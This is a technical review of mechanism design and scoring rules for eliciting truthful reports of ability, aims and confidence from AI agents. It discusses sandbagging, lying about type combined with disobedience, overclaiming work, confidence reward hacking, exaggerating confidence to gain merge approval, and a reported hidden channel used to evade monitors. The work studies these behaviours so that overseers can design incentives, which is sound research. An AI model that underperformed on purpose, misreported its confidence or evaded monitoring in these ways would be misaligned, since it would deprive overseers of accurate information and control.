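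They require only that every type can claim to be itself and that the relation is transitive. If a strong reviewer can pass for a middling one, and a middling one for a weak one, then the strong reviewer can pass for the weak one by overlooking bugs on purpose. The weak reviewer can't pass for the strong one, because scoring like a strong reviewer requires finding the bugs.

Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden capabilities tended to survive attempts to elicit them. They also mention that adding a small amount of noise to an AI model can expose some deliberate underperformance. In the theoretical model, this technique reduces the number of weaker types that a strong agent can imitate.

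The asymmetry holds for demonstrations of ability but not for statements. Any agent can write that it reviewed all forty files, and many in OverclaimBench falsely made similar claims. Even for tests, the asymmetry holds only if the principal protects the test, because a weak model that has memorised the answers can pass without having the ability. Finding a bug proves skill, but nothing comparable proves good intentions, so an agent with bad aims can usually claim to have good ones.

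### The revelation principle

A principal could elicit information through an interview, a battery of tests, a trial period or some other scheme. The revelation principle states that a direct scheme can produce any outcome that such a scheme can produce in equilibrium (when the agent plays a strategy it can't improve on). In a direct scheme, the agent truthfully reports its type and then follows the principal's recommendation. The principal can therefore limit her search to direct schemes that recommend only actions the reported type can carry out, and under which the agent can't gain by lying, disobeying or both.

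The proof adds an intermediary to any existing scheme, such as a ten-question interview that decides the agent's permissions. The agent has a best strategy in the original scheme, which may include evasive answers. In the new scheme, the agent tells the intermediary its type. The intermediary submits the answers that an agent of that type would have given and receives the decision. It then tells the agent what an agent of that type would have done next, for each signal it might receive. The rewards stay the same. If the agent reports its type truthfully and follows this plan, the outcome is the same as in the original scheme.

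Suppose the agent instead claims to be some other type t̂ and then acts as it likes. It could have done the same under the interview by giving t̂'s answers, because an agent that can pass for t̂ can send any message that t̂ can send. The agent was already playing its best strategy under the interview, so the lie would not have made it better off there, and it doesn't now. For the other half of the proof, a direct scheme is itself one of the possible schemes, so it can't produce anything outside the set.

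Agents tell the truth in the equivalent direct scheme, but the result is the same as in the interview. If evasive agents escaped restrictions in the interview, truthful agents escape them in the direct scheme, because the intermediary responds to their truthful reports as it would have responded to the evasive answers. The theorem also establishes only that telling the truth is one of the agent's best strategies, so some lie may serve it equally well.

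### A lie followed by disobedience

Suppose the developer gives each new agent a trial review. An agent that scores high gets large jobs, but must ask before merging any change into the product. An agent that scores low gets small jobs and may merge changes that look sound to it, but must pass the rest to a person. She gives low scorers more freedom to merge because a weak agent can do less damage.

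A capable agent that likes to see its own changes merged might value its options as follows:

| Trial score | What the agent does afterwards | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High | Follows the rule | 3 |
| High | Ignores the rule as far as its permissions allow | Less than 3 |
| Low, on purpose | Follows the rule | 2 |
| Low, on purpose | Merges everything | 5 |

The agent gets 3 if it tells the truth and obeys. It gets 2 if it only lies and less than 3 if it only disobeys, so checking for each separately would reveal no problem, but it gets 5 if it does both. The developer therefore has to compare telling the truth with lying and then taking whichever action the agent likes most. To make telling the truth worthwhile, she must add a reward of at least 2 for a high score, which raises the 3 to at least 5. A weak agent can't get this reward because it can't score high.

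A penalty of 2 for a low score would have the same effect, since only the difference matters to the capable agent. She can also ban low scorers from anything that a weak agent couldn't have done, which takes nothing from agents that really are weak. But she can't ban them from merging, because weak agents need to merge to do their work.

If the developer can vary only permissions, she has no separate reward to add. The capable agent values the permissions for high scorers at 3 and those for low scorers at 5, so it fails the trial on purpose, which is sandbagging. The developer can only give high scorers more or low scorers less until the capable agent no longer prefers the low scorers' permissions. The designer in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) also lacks payments and has only a scoring rule and a rule for approving actions.

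### Two conditions on what rewards can achieve

The developer might want a policy that specifies an action for every type of agent and every signal. Bergemann and colleagues show that whether rewards can sustain such a policy depends on two cycle conditions, one on behaviour within a report and one on the choice between reports. They assume that there are finitely many types and that rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state.

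#### Within one report

Take an agent whose type the developer already knows, so that only its signal is private. Let U(a, s) be its expected payoff from action a after signal s, and let the policy prescribe a₁ after signal s₁ and a₂ after s₂. With two signals the condition is

U(a₁, s₁) + U(a₂, s₂) ≥ U(a₂, s₁) + U(a₁, s₂).

The agent's payoffs from matching actions to signals as prescribed must add up to at least as much as its payoffs from swapping them. Rewards don't appear in this inequality because the reward for an action is the same after either signal, so it cancels when we add the two requirements for obedience.

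Suppose the policy is to approve code that looks clean and flag code that looks suspicious. An agent that gets 4 from any approval and nothing from flagging just meets the condition, because the prescribed actions add up to 4 and so do the swapped ones. A bonus of 4 for flagging makes it indifferent between the two actions, and so willing to follow the policy. If the agent instead gets 5 from approving suspicious code and 4 from approving clean code, the prescribed actions still add up to 4 but the swapped ones add up to 5, so the condition fails. A bonus of 5 or more would get it to flag suspicious code, but it would then flag clean code too. Rewards for actions can therefore offset a general preference for approving code, but not a stronger preference for approving suspicious code than clean code.

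With more than two signals, the same must hold around every cycle of signals s₁, …, s_K, where the last leads back to the first:

Σ [U(a_k, s_k) − U(a_{k+1}, s_k)] ≥ 0.

#### Across reports

Let G_t(t̂) be what type t expects if it claims to be t̂, faces the rewards meant for t̂, and then chooses its favourite action after each signal. This number already includes the gain from disobedience. In the trial example, the capable agent's value is 3 for its own report and 5 for the weak agent's. The condition covers every cycle of types in which each can pass for the next:

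Σ [G_{t_k}(t_k) − G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})] ≥ 0.

The condition on circles requires that, if every type in a circle passed itself off as the next one, their gains and losses would not add up to a net gain. If they did, no set of bonuses for particular reports could keep every type honest, because a bonus that keeps one type honest also tempts the type before it to lie. A policy is workable exactly when the condition on signals holds for every type and the developer can choose rewards for actions that satisfy the condition on circles. If agents receive no signals, share the same actions and can all make any claim, the condition on circles reduces to one that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987.

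In the trial example there is no circle to check, because the weak agent can't imitate the capable one. More generally, if one type can imitate a second and the second can imitate a third, then the first can imitate the third. All the types in a circle can therefore imitate one another, so the condition restricts only agents that can pass the same tests. This means concealed ability alone never makes a policy unworkable if the developer can offer rewards as large as needed.

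Concealed aims are harder to deal with. Suppose two reviewing agents are equally able, but one is eager to merge and the other is cautious. The developer wants to give the eager agent narrow permissions and the cautious one wide permissions. The eager agent values wide permissions at 5 and narrow ones at 3, while the cautious agent values them at 4 and 3. Truthful reports give them a total of 3 + 4 = 7, and swapping reports gives them 5 + 3 = 8, so the condition fails. A bonus of 2 would persuade the eager agent to admit that it is eager. But the cautious agent would then also claim to be eager, because it would lose only 1 by getting narrow permissions instead of wide ones.

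Bergemann and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, a computer can check whether suitable rewards exist by solving a linear program. The time this takes grows manageably with the size of the problem. They have no comparable general method for finding the best policy.

### Sandbagging when permissions are the only tool

AI companies already tie permissions to test results. Bergemann and colleagues quote published policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards for more capable models before release, and analyse how a principal should set permissions when a model can choose its test score strategically.

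In their example, θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the ideal action is a = θ. The principal's loss is (a − θ)². The agent knows θ but would like to choose θ + b, where b > 0 is its bias. Its ability c is the highest action it can take. The principal can set only a cap, such as a spending limit, and the cap may depend on the agent's test score.

If she knew the bias b, the best cap would be 1 − b. When the cap binds, the agent's action stays at the cap while the ideal action ranges from b below the cap up to 1. The action is too high by b at one end of this range and too low by 1 minus the cap at the other. The best cap makes these errors average zero, which happens when the two amounts are equal. A more biased agent should therefore get a lower cap, and an agent too weak to reach its cap doesn't need one.

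But she has to rely on the test for this information, and an agent can get any score below its true ability. It will do so whenever a lower score brings a higher cap. Scores are therefore truthful only if the cap never falls as the score rises.

If bias falls as ability rises, the principal does as well as if she knew every agent's ability and bias. In one of the paper's illustrations, the bias is 0.5 − 0.4c. The most able agent (c = 1) has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9, while an agent with c = 0.5 can't go above 0.5 anyway. No agent gains by underperforming, and a weak agent can't fake a high score to get the looser cap.

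If bias rises with ability, the paper proves that the principal can do no better than to ignore test scores and set one cap for every agent. Suppose an agent with ability c has a bias of 0.4c − 0.1. The most able agent, with c = 1, should get a cap of 0.7, but an agent with c = 0.75 can safely use its full ability. The most able agent would therefore score 0.75 on purpose to get the higher cap. The best common cap is 1 minus the root mean square bias of the agents it restrains, which is about 0.75 in this example if abilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

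In a mixed case, where agents of intermediate ability are the most biased, the principal puts them under a common cap. She loosens the cap only for the most able agents, who can prove that their ability is above this range.

The paper does not establish which ordering holds for real models, and the answer may differ between kinds of bias. The example also assumes that the principal knows how bias depends on ability, so she can infer either from the other. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that simple caps are not always the best permissions, though they came close in simulations. The futility also depends on the principal having no rewards to offer. With a finite number of ability levels, a principal who could pay for high scores could impose the caps she wants, by the same logic as the payment of 2 in the trial example.

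Payments would not help if the agents were equally able and differed only in bias. Suppose the bias is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The principal would like to set caps of 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, but every agent would claim the smaller bias to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, as long as biases aren't too large, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions. In this example, the best single cap is about 0.78. A bonus for admitting the larger bias would fail for the same reason as with the eager and cautious reviewers. The more biased agent loses more from a tight cap, so a bonus large enough to make it report honestly would also lead the less biased agent to claim the larger bias.

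### Commitment

The capable agent gives up a payoff of 5 because the developer has promised it 3 plus a reward of 2. Once the agent has scored high, the developer knows what it can do and would rather keep the restrictions and skip the reward. An agent that foresees this will fail the trial after all. The proof of the revelation principle depends on the same kind of promise, because the intermediary learns the agent's exact type and must still respond as if it knew only the interview answers.

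Bergemann and colleagues assume that the principal keeps her word. Published safety policies are a partial commitment, but companies revise them. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies the paper cites were both in version 2.0.

The economics blog Knowledge Problem objects that the model gives the principal a fixed set of beliefs and gives nobody the authority to change the rules when conditions change. Its preferred example is a system for electricity grids in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. The price corrects excess demand automatically, and an operator can revise the market's rules. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills. The trial shows that such a system can work where meters record how much power each device used, which is easier to measure than whether an agent reviewed code carefully.

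The two concerns conflict. A developer who can rewrite the rules can correct her mistakes, but she can also cancel the reward. She could reduce the conflict by settling in advance which promises will still hold after a revision.

### The cost and size of rewards

In training, a reward is just a number and increasing it uses no resources, so it makes some sense to assume that the developer can give rewards of any size. The part of the paper on several agents, which scores their reports against one another, relies heavily on this assumption. It is less natural for an agent already in use, where the obvious rewards are computing power, longer running time or wider access. The developer may have wanted to withhold wider access from a capable agent.

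The model adds rewards to preferences that stay fixed, but training rewards change the preferences themselves. An agent that has received many rewards for high scores may no longer be the type that the developer designed the scheme for.

She also needs to know roughly how much each type would gain from lying. For hidden ability, free rewards make this easier, because any reward of 2 or more works and she can offer more than she thinks is needed. But no bonus of any size separates the eager reviewers from the cautious ones.

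Modeling a ban as a reward of minus infinity is also problematic, because it assumes that an agent can't take a forbidden action or would never want to. According to Knowledge Problem, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had turned an internal software tool into a hidden communications channel while the people monitoring them noticed little.

Bergemann and colleagues classify schemes by what the principal can observe, which limits what she can achieve even with unlimited rewards. If she can measure neither the action nor the state, she cannot elicit the agent's private information. If she can measure only the state, for example by learning later whether the code had a flaw, she can reward accurate predictions and so learn what the agent believes, but not what it wants or is able to do. If she can measure both exactly, she can set a reward for every combination of action and state and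 get the outcome she would choose herself.

### Whether the agent responds

There is some evidence that models respond to the consequences of a report, as the scheme requires. Bergemann and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to "unlearning" (training that removes a capability). They also cite a 2025 finding that leading models can distinguish test transcripts from real use with accuracy well above chance.

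This supports the theory's prediction of sandbagging more strongly than it supports the remedy. A model that underperforms when a prompt describes a threat may not stop hiding its ability when another prompt offers it a reward, let alone respond to the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the threat fixed, vary the reward for a high score, and see whether performance recovers at some reward level.

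### Reports and actions over time

In the original static model, the agent reports once, acts once and receives its reward. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, October 2026) extends the model to many periods. In each period, the agent reports, receives permissions and a recommendation, gets a private signal and acts. Its abilities, aims and beliefs may change between periods, partly because of its earlier actions.

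The principal no longer needs to observe the action. The rewards she gives depend on public outcomes that the action makes more or less likely, such as a bug that surfaces after release. This fits the developer's position better, because she can seldom see how carefully an agent read a file. Tian also lets rewards cost the principal something, and distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do.

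The revelation principle still holds after these changes. A scheme now has to meet three requirements in every period. After a truthful report, the agent's best action must be the recommended one. A truthful report must be at least as good for the agent as any false one, even if the agent can lie and then take whichever action it prefers. The future value the principal has promised must equal the value the scheme delivers. It is enough to rule out a single deviation at a time if the relationship ends at some point or payoffs in the distant future count for very little.

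Future permissions can now serve as a reward. A developer who can't pay the capable agent 2 today could promise it wider access next quarter. If the agent values a future payoff at 80% of a present one, the promised access must be worth at least 2.5 to it. But the scheme then depends more on the developer keeping her promises, and Tian assumes that the principal commits at the outset to rules for the whole relationship.

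In one of Tian's examples, the principal has a reason to grant autonomy in stages. At first she gives the agent less control than she would if she knew its type, because an agent with private information can extract a better deal. The part of the restriction due to this initial information shrinks as the agent's type changes and the information becomes less relevant. If half of the type's current value carries over to the next period, this part halves each period. A second part arises when rewards can't respond strongly enough to the agent's actions. This part may not shrink, because an agent with more control needs a stronger incentive to use it as recommended. The principal therefore can't assume that restrictions should loosen with time. The calculation assumes that the principal's decisions don't affect how the type changes, so it doesn't cover retraining.

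Another example concerns test scores that influence later deployment. The test measures performance perfectly, but the principal uses the result only some of the time, and when she does, a higher score makes deployment less likely. An agent of ability η then performs at

η − δBων,

or at zero if that is negative. Here δ is the weight the agent gives to the future, B is what deployment is worth to it, ω is the probability that the principal uses the score, and ν is how sharply a higher score reduces its chance of deployment. Take an agent with ability 0.8, and let δ = 0.9, B = 1 and ν = 0.4. If the principal never uses the score, the agent performs at 0.8. If she uses it half the time, it performs at 0.62, and if she always uses it, at 0.44. The test is equally accurate throughout, but the more she relies on it, the more the agent holds back.

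In this example, every agent lowers its score by the same amount unless the score reaches zero. A principal who knew how much the agents valued deployment could calculate this reduction and add it back to recover their true abilities. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether a score of 0.44 comes from a weak agent that doesn't care about deployment or a strong one that does.

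## Scoring an agent's stated confidence

The developer can reward accurate predictions about anything she will eventually learn, such as whether a serious bug surfaces within a month of release. The agent states a probability when it finishes its review, and she scores that number a month later. (Peer scoring, which compares agents' reports with one another, does not need the outcome.)

### Why the truthful probability scores best

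A scoring rule gives a score to every combination of stated probability and outcome. It is proper if an agent that believes the probability is p can't expect a better score from any other number, and strictly proper if every other number has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the rule that Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. If the agent states q, its loss is (q − a)², where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes p therefore expects a loss of

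p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by stating p.

Suppose the reviewer believes the code has a 0.7 chance of being free of serious bugs. If it says 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it says 0.9, its expected loss rises by 0.04 to 0.25. Exaggerating raises the expected loss by the square of the exaggeration, so saying 0.75 adds only 0.0025. Even a small benefit from looking confident, such as permission to act without asking, could outweigh that.

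Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the distance between q and a, the same reviewer would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 and only 0.30 by saying 1, so it would claim certainty. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened and, unlike the Brier loss, has no upper limit.

An agent's stated confidence can be truthful but uninformative. If nine in ten releases are clean, an agent that always reports 0.9 without reading anything is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier loss of 0.09. An agent that can tell clean releases from faulty ones gets a lower loss, so the Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish between releases.

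### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't ask for a probability. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a coding agent succeeds if its patch passes the unit tests. An agent that submits a patch it doubts may score higher than one that reports finding no fix, and can't score lower.

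To remove the incentive to guess, a grader can take away k points for a wrong answer. An agent with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)k from answering and zero from abstaining. Answering is better when p > k/(1 + k). If the grader wants answers only when confidence is above t, she sets t = k/(1 + k), which gives

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points for 90%.

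Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If a test penalizes wrong answers but doesn't reveal the penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on what the penalty is. When the threshold is stated, the best policy at any threshold is to answer if confidence is above it and otherwise say "I don't know". An evaluator can check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

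A test at a single threshold t shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below t. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that combining tests at every threshold produces a proper scoring rule for a stated confidence. If the agent states confidence c, the grader enters its answer in every test with a threshold below c. When the test at threshold t has weight w(t), a right answer earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) over the same range. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². This score equals one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss.

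### Training with a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train a 7-billion-parameter model. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence truthfully.

The model trained on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with one or both paragraphs removed from some questions. The calibration measure sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, produced 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37, while the combined reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. On math problems, the combined reward reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10.

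The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets the model had not trained on, the average gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. A gap of 0.21 is still too large for a developer who needs to distinguish 80% from 95%.

The reward must include the point for a right answer. If the Brier loss is the whole reward, a truthful model whose answer has probability p of being right expects −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.7. A model can get zero instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and produced it in a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives that model's accuracy in percent on their version of the two-paragraph questions.

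| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One point, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| One point, minus the Brier loss | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

With twice the Brier loss, the expected reward of a truthful model is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model therefore gains by giving up on hard questions and trying the easy ones, which fits the pattern in the table. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. However, the same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of math problems and reduced it to almost nothing on another. The theory identifies which rewards a model could exploit, but doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit them during training. For proper rules, Tan and colleagues' condition is that a right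 answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero.

This is another case where an agent gains by combining a report with an action. The agent deliberately answers badly, so its stated confidence of 0 is truthful. A coding agent rewarded only for predicting its own success could likewise submit a patch it knows will fail and predict that failure.

These experiments used small models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) and questions with a single answer that a program could check. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to confidence a model expresses while still reasoning.

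### How well agents predict their own success

Agents without such training tend to be overconfident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task for the probability that they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. This average gap of 55 points implies a Brier loss of at least 0.55², or about 0.30, regardless of how the individual estimates varied. Always answering 50% would have given a lower loss of 0.25.

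Asking the agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, although they remained overconfident. A developer can do this without any retraining.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. It turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

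Overconfidence and failure to distinguish likely successes from likely failures are separate faults with separate remedies. If an agent's numbers are too high but still rank tasks correctly, the principal can correct them from its history, for example by treating "90%" as 60% if that is how often such claims proved right. This kind of correction won't help with the second fault.

### Confidence at every step

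On a long job, an agent can state its confidence many times. The reviewer might put its chance of completing a sound review at 80% after ten files, then at 50% after a tool fails. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) works out how to score such a sequence. The truthful number at step t is the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far, so it can fall as well as rise.

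Their score is a weighted sum,

w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

where F_t is the number stated at step t, Y is the final outcome and S is a strictly proper rule, here written so that higher is better. The evaluator fixes the weights in advance, and all of them must be positive. By default, early steps count more, because a misjudgment there can affect everything that follows. A four-step job would have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each number affects only its own term, so the agent does best by being truthful at every step. This assumes that the numbers don't change the course of the job. A principal who takes over whenever confidence drops would break that assumption.

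Evaluators often reduce the sequence to one number and score that instead. Suppose the reviewer truthfully says 0.5 at the first step and then learns enough to believe 0.9. Three common shortcuts each go wrong:

- If only the last number counts, the agent has no reason to be truthful at the first step.
- If the average counts, truthful reports give 0.7. The agent would do better to say 1 at the second step, which brings the average to 0.75 and closer to its real belief.
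- If the lowest number counts, the early 0.5 holds the score down, so the agent would have done better to overstate its confidence at the start.

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents that use tools. The agent, Gemma 4 31B, mostly stated confidences of about 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Under the logarithmic rule, it scored on average 5.66 points worse than it would have by stating the overall success rate at every step. After the researchers corrected the stated confidences to match observed frequencies, the average score was 0.008 points better than the score from always stating the overall rate. The agent's confidence was therefore almost no help in predicting which runs would succeed.

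The correction changed AUROC, a common measure, by only 0.01. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It depends only on ranking, so it can't show whether an agent that states 95% confidence succeeds 95% of the time. The size of the 5.66-point gap depends partly on the logarithmic rule, which penalizes near-certain predictions very heavily when they are wrong.

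Some runs end before there is an outcome to score. In WebShop, a simulated shopping task, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The researchers excluded another 192 that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such errors are probably related to whether it would have succeeded. The runs that reached the limit were about three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Scoring only the finished runs would leave out many of the harder tasks.

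The ideal solution is to estimate how likely each interrupted run was to succeed and weight its score accordingly. Raghu and colleagues also use a simpler method that counts interrupted runs as failures. The truthful report is then the probability of succeeding within the step limit, which is lower than the probability of succeeding eventually. A developer could avoid confusion between the two by asking from the start for the probability of success within the limit. Neither method works if a monitor stops runs because they look likely to fail.

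### Whether the number guides the agent's actions

A model can state a probability when asked and then act on something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then applied two tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences.

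One test checks whether the stated probability includes all the relevant information the model used. If it does, also knowing the model's decision would not improve a prediction of the outcome. Suppose the code reviewer gives two files the same 20% chance of a bug but blocks only one of them, and across many such pairs the blocked files turn out to be faulty more often. The decisions must then reflect information that the stated probability left out.

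The other test checks whether the model's decisions change with its stated probability of disease. As that probability rises, the model should shift toward actions that make more sense when the patient is ill.

The researchers used four tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of completeness, and recalibrating the numbers didn't change this. Using a second method to measure the size of the failure, they found a clear gain from knowing the decision in only eight combinations. On average, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models.

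The decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They did so consistently in nine combinations of model and task. In six others, the data were compatible with no shift between some probability levels, and in one, Llama on the fever task, the decisions moved the wrong way. The stronger models' probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete summaries of what their decisions reflect.

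Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would score the probabilities by squared error, the Brier rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. This could mean that the models were already giving their best estimates, or that announcing a score has no effect on them. The result does not support relying on a promised score to improve honesty, but experiments by Damani and colleagues show that training a model on a score can improve its calibration.

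Passing both tests would not prove that the number is the model's real belief. A model that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the completeness test. A sufficiently capable deceiver could pass both by choosing its actions to fit its false reports.

### Agents that dislike risk

The proof that truth scores best assumes that the agent cares only about its average score. Liu and Saona (2026) give an example where this assumption fails in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. An investor pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (r − x)²], where r is the stated probability that a project succeeds and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst believes the probability is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5.

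If the investor knows exactly how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments so that the analyst's satisfaction, instead of the money, follows the Brier rule. If she doesn't, she can reward the analyst with a chance of winning a fixed prize and use the same formula to set that chance. Liu and Saona trace this approach to work by Lambert in 2011. Telling the truth gives the analyst an 81.25% chance of the prize, while saying 0.5 gives a 75% chance. Anyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

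For language models, this problem depends on where the reward comes from. A model trained to maximise its average score has no obvious reason to shade its reports toward 0.5. An agent rewarded with computing power might have one, if the first hour of computing were worth more to it than the tenth.

### Agents that must work to find out

A proper scoring rule makes an agent report what it believes, but may not give the agent enough reason to investigate first. Suppose an agent is reviewing a file that is equally likely to contain a bug or not, and reading the file would move its probability of a bug to 0.9 or 0.1. If its reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, it expects 0.75 without reading and 0.91 after reading. If reading also carries a penalty of more than 0.16, the agent will skip the file and truthfully report 0.5. Whether a model faces such a penalty depends on its training, but penalizing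 long runs would be one example.

The principal could multiply all the rewards until reading the file is worth the effort. If she has to keep them between 0 and 1, she can use a different rule. For this file, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's number is on the correct side of 0.5, 0 if it is on the wrong side, and 0.5 if the agent says exactly 0.5. Under this rule, reading raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 instead of 0.16. Economists call this a V-shaped rule because a truthful agent's expected reward, plotted against its belief, forms a V with its point at the agent's initial belief. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that this rule is optimal when the agent's only choice is whether to make the effort. Liu and Saona find that a rule with its point in the same place is also optimal for the risk-averse agents they study.

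The stronger incentive makes the reports less precise. The V-shaped rule gives the same score to a report of 0.6 as to 0.9, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A principal who wants both effort and an exact number can combine it with the Brier score. With weights of 90% on the V-shaped rule and 10% on the Brier score, the gain from reading is still 0.376, and only the truthful report is optimal.

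Lu and colleagues apply such rules to written reports, using students' reviews of one another's homework. A language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. A proper rule scores the result, treating a point the student doesn't mention as if the student had stated its usual frequency. Asking a model to grade the text directly can reward invented comments, which this method avoids. A developer could score a code review in the same way, but she would need a trustworthy review of the same code for comparison, and the language model would have to interpret both correctly.

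## Confidence reports that decide whether the agent may act

Suppose the reviewer also proposes changes to the code, and the developer lets it merge a change without asking if it reports a probability of at least 0.8 (the approval threshold) that the change works. The reported probability now affects both the reviewer's accuracy score and whether it may merge the change, but a scoring rule makes truthful reporting optimal only for the score.

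Lauri Lovén and four co-authors study this arrangement in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. An agent whose action has a true chance p of succeeding states a confidence r and receives

w_C S(r, p) + w_A q(r) R.

Here S is the expected score from a strictly proper rule, q(r) is the probability that the principal approves the action, and R is the task reward, which the agent gets only after approval. The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and autonomous action count in the agent's payoff. Under the Brier rule, the part of S that depends on the report is −(r − p)².

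### A threshold at 0.8

Let the calibration weight be 1 and let an approved action be worth 0.04 to the agent, so that w_A R = 0.04. An agent with a true chance of 0.65 that says so loses nothing on accuracy but can't merge its change. If it says 0.8, it loses 0.15² = 0.0225 on accuracy and gains 0.04 from approval, so the lie leaves it 0.0175 better off. In general it gains by exaggerating when

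w_A R > w_C (0.8 − p)²,

which here means any true chance between 0.6 and 0.8.

| True chance | Cost of saying 0.8 | Gain from approval | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.04 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

In these cases the agent never reports more than 0.8, because exaggerating further increases the penalty without any added benefit, so its reports cluster exactly at the threshold. Correcting them using the agent's history helps only a little. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the developer will learn that a report of 0.8 corresponds to a 70% chance on average, but she still can't tell whether a particular report of 0.8 reflects a 61% or a 79% chance.

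Catching the exaggeration also takes many outcomes. By the researchers' formula, about 270 are enough to detect a gap of 0.15 with a 5% risk of error in each direction, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

In the model, the developer scores every report, including reports on changes she rejected. She could do this by trying rejected changes in a copy of the product. If she scored only merged changes, the incentive could reverse. An agent with a 90% chance of success expects a Brier loss of 0.09 from a truthful report, which is more than the 0.04 it gains from approval, so it would do better to report low confidence and have its change rejected.

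### Approval that rises with the report

The developer could drop the threshold and approve at random, with a probability equal to the stated confidence. If the task reward is 1, the agent then maximises

−w_C (r − p)² + w_A r.

Raising r slightly changes this by −2w_C (r − p) + w_A per unit, and setting that to zero gives

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

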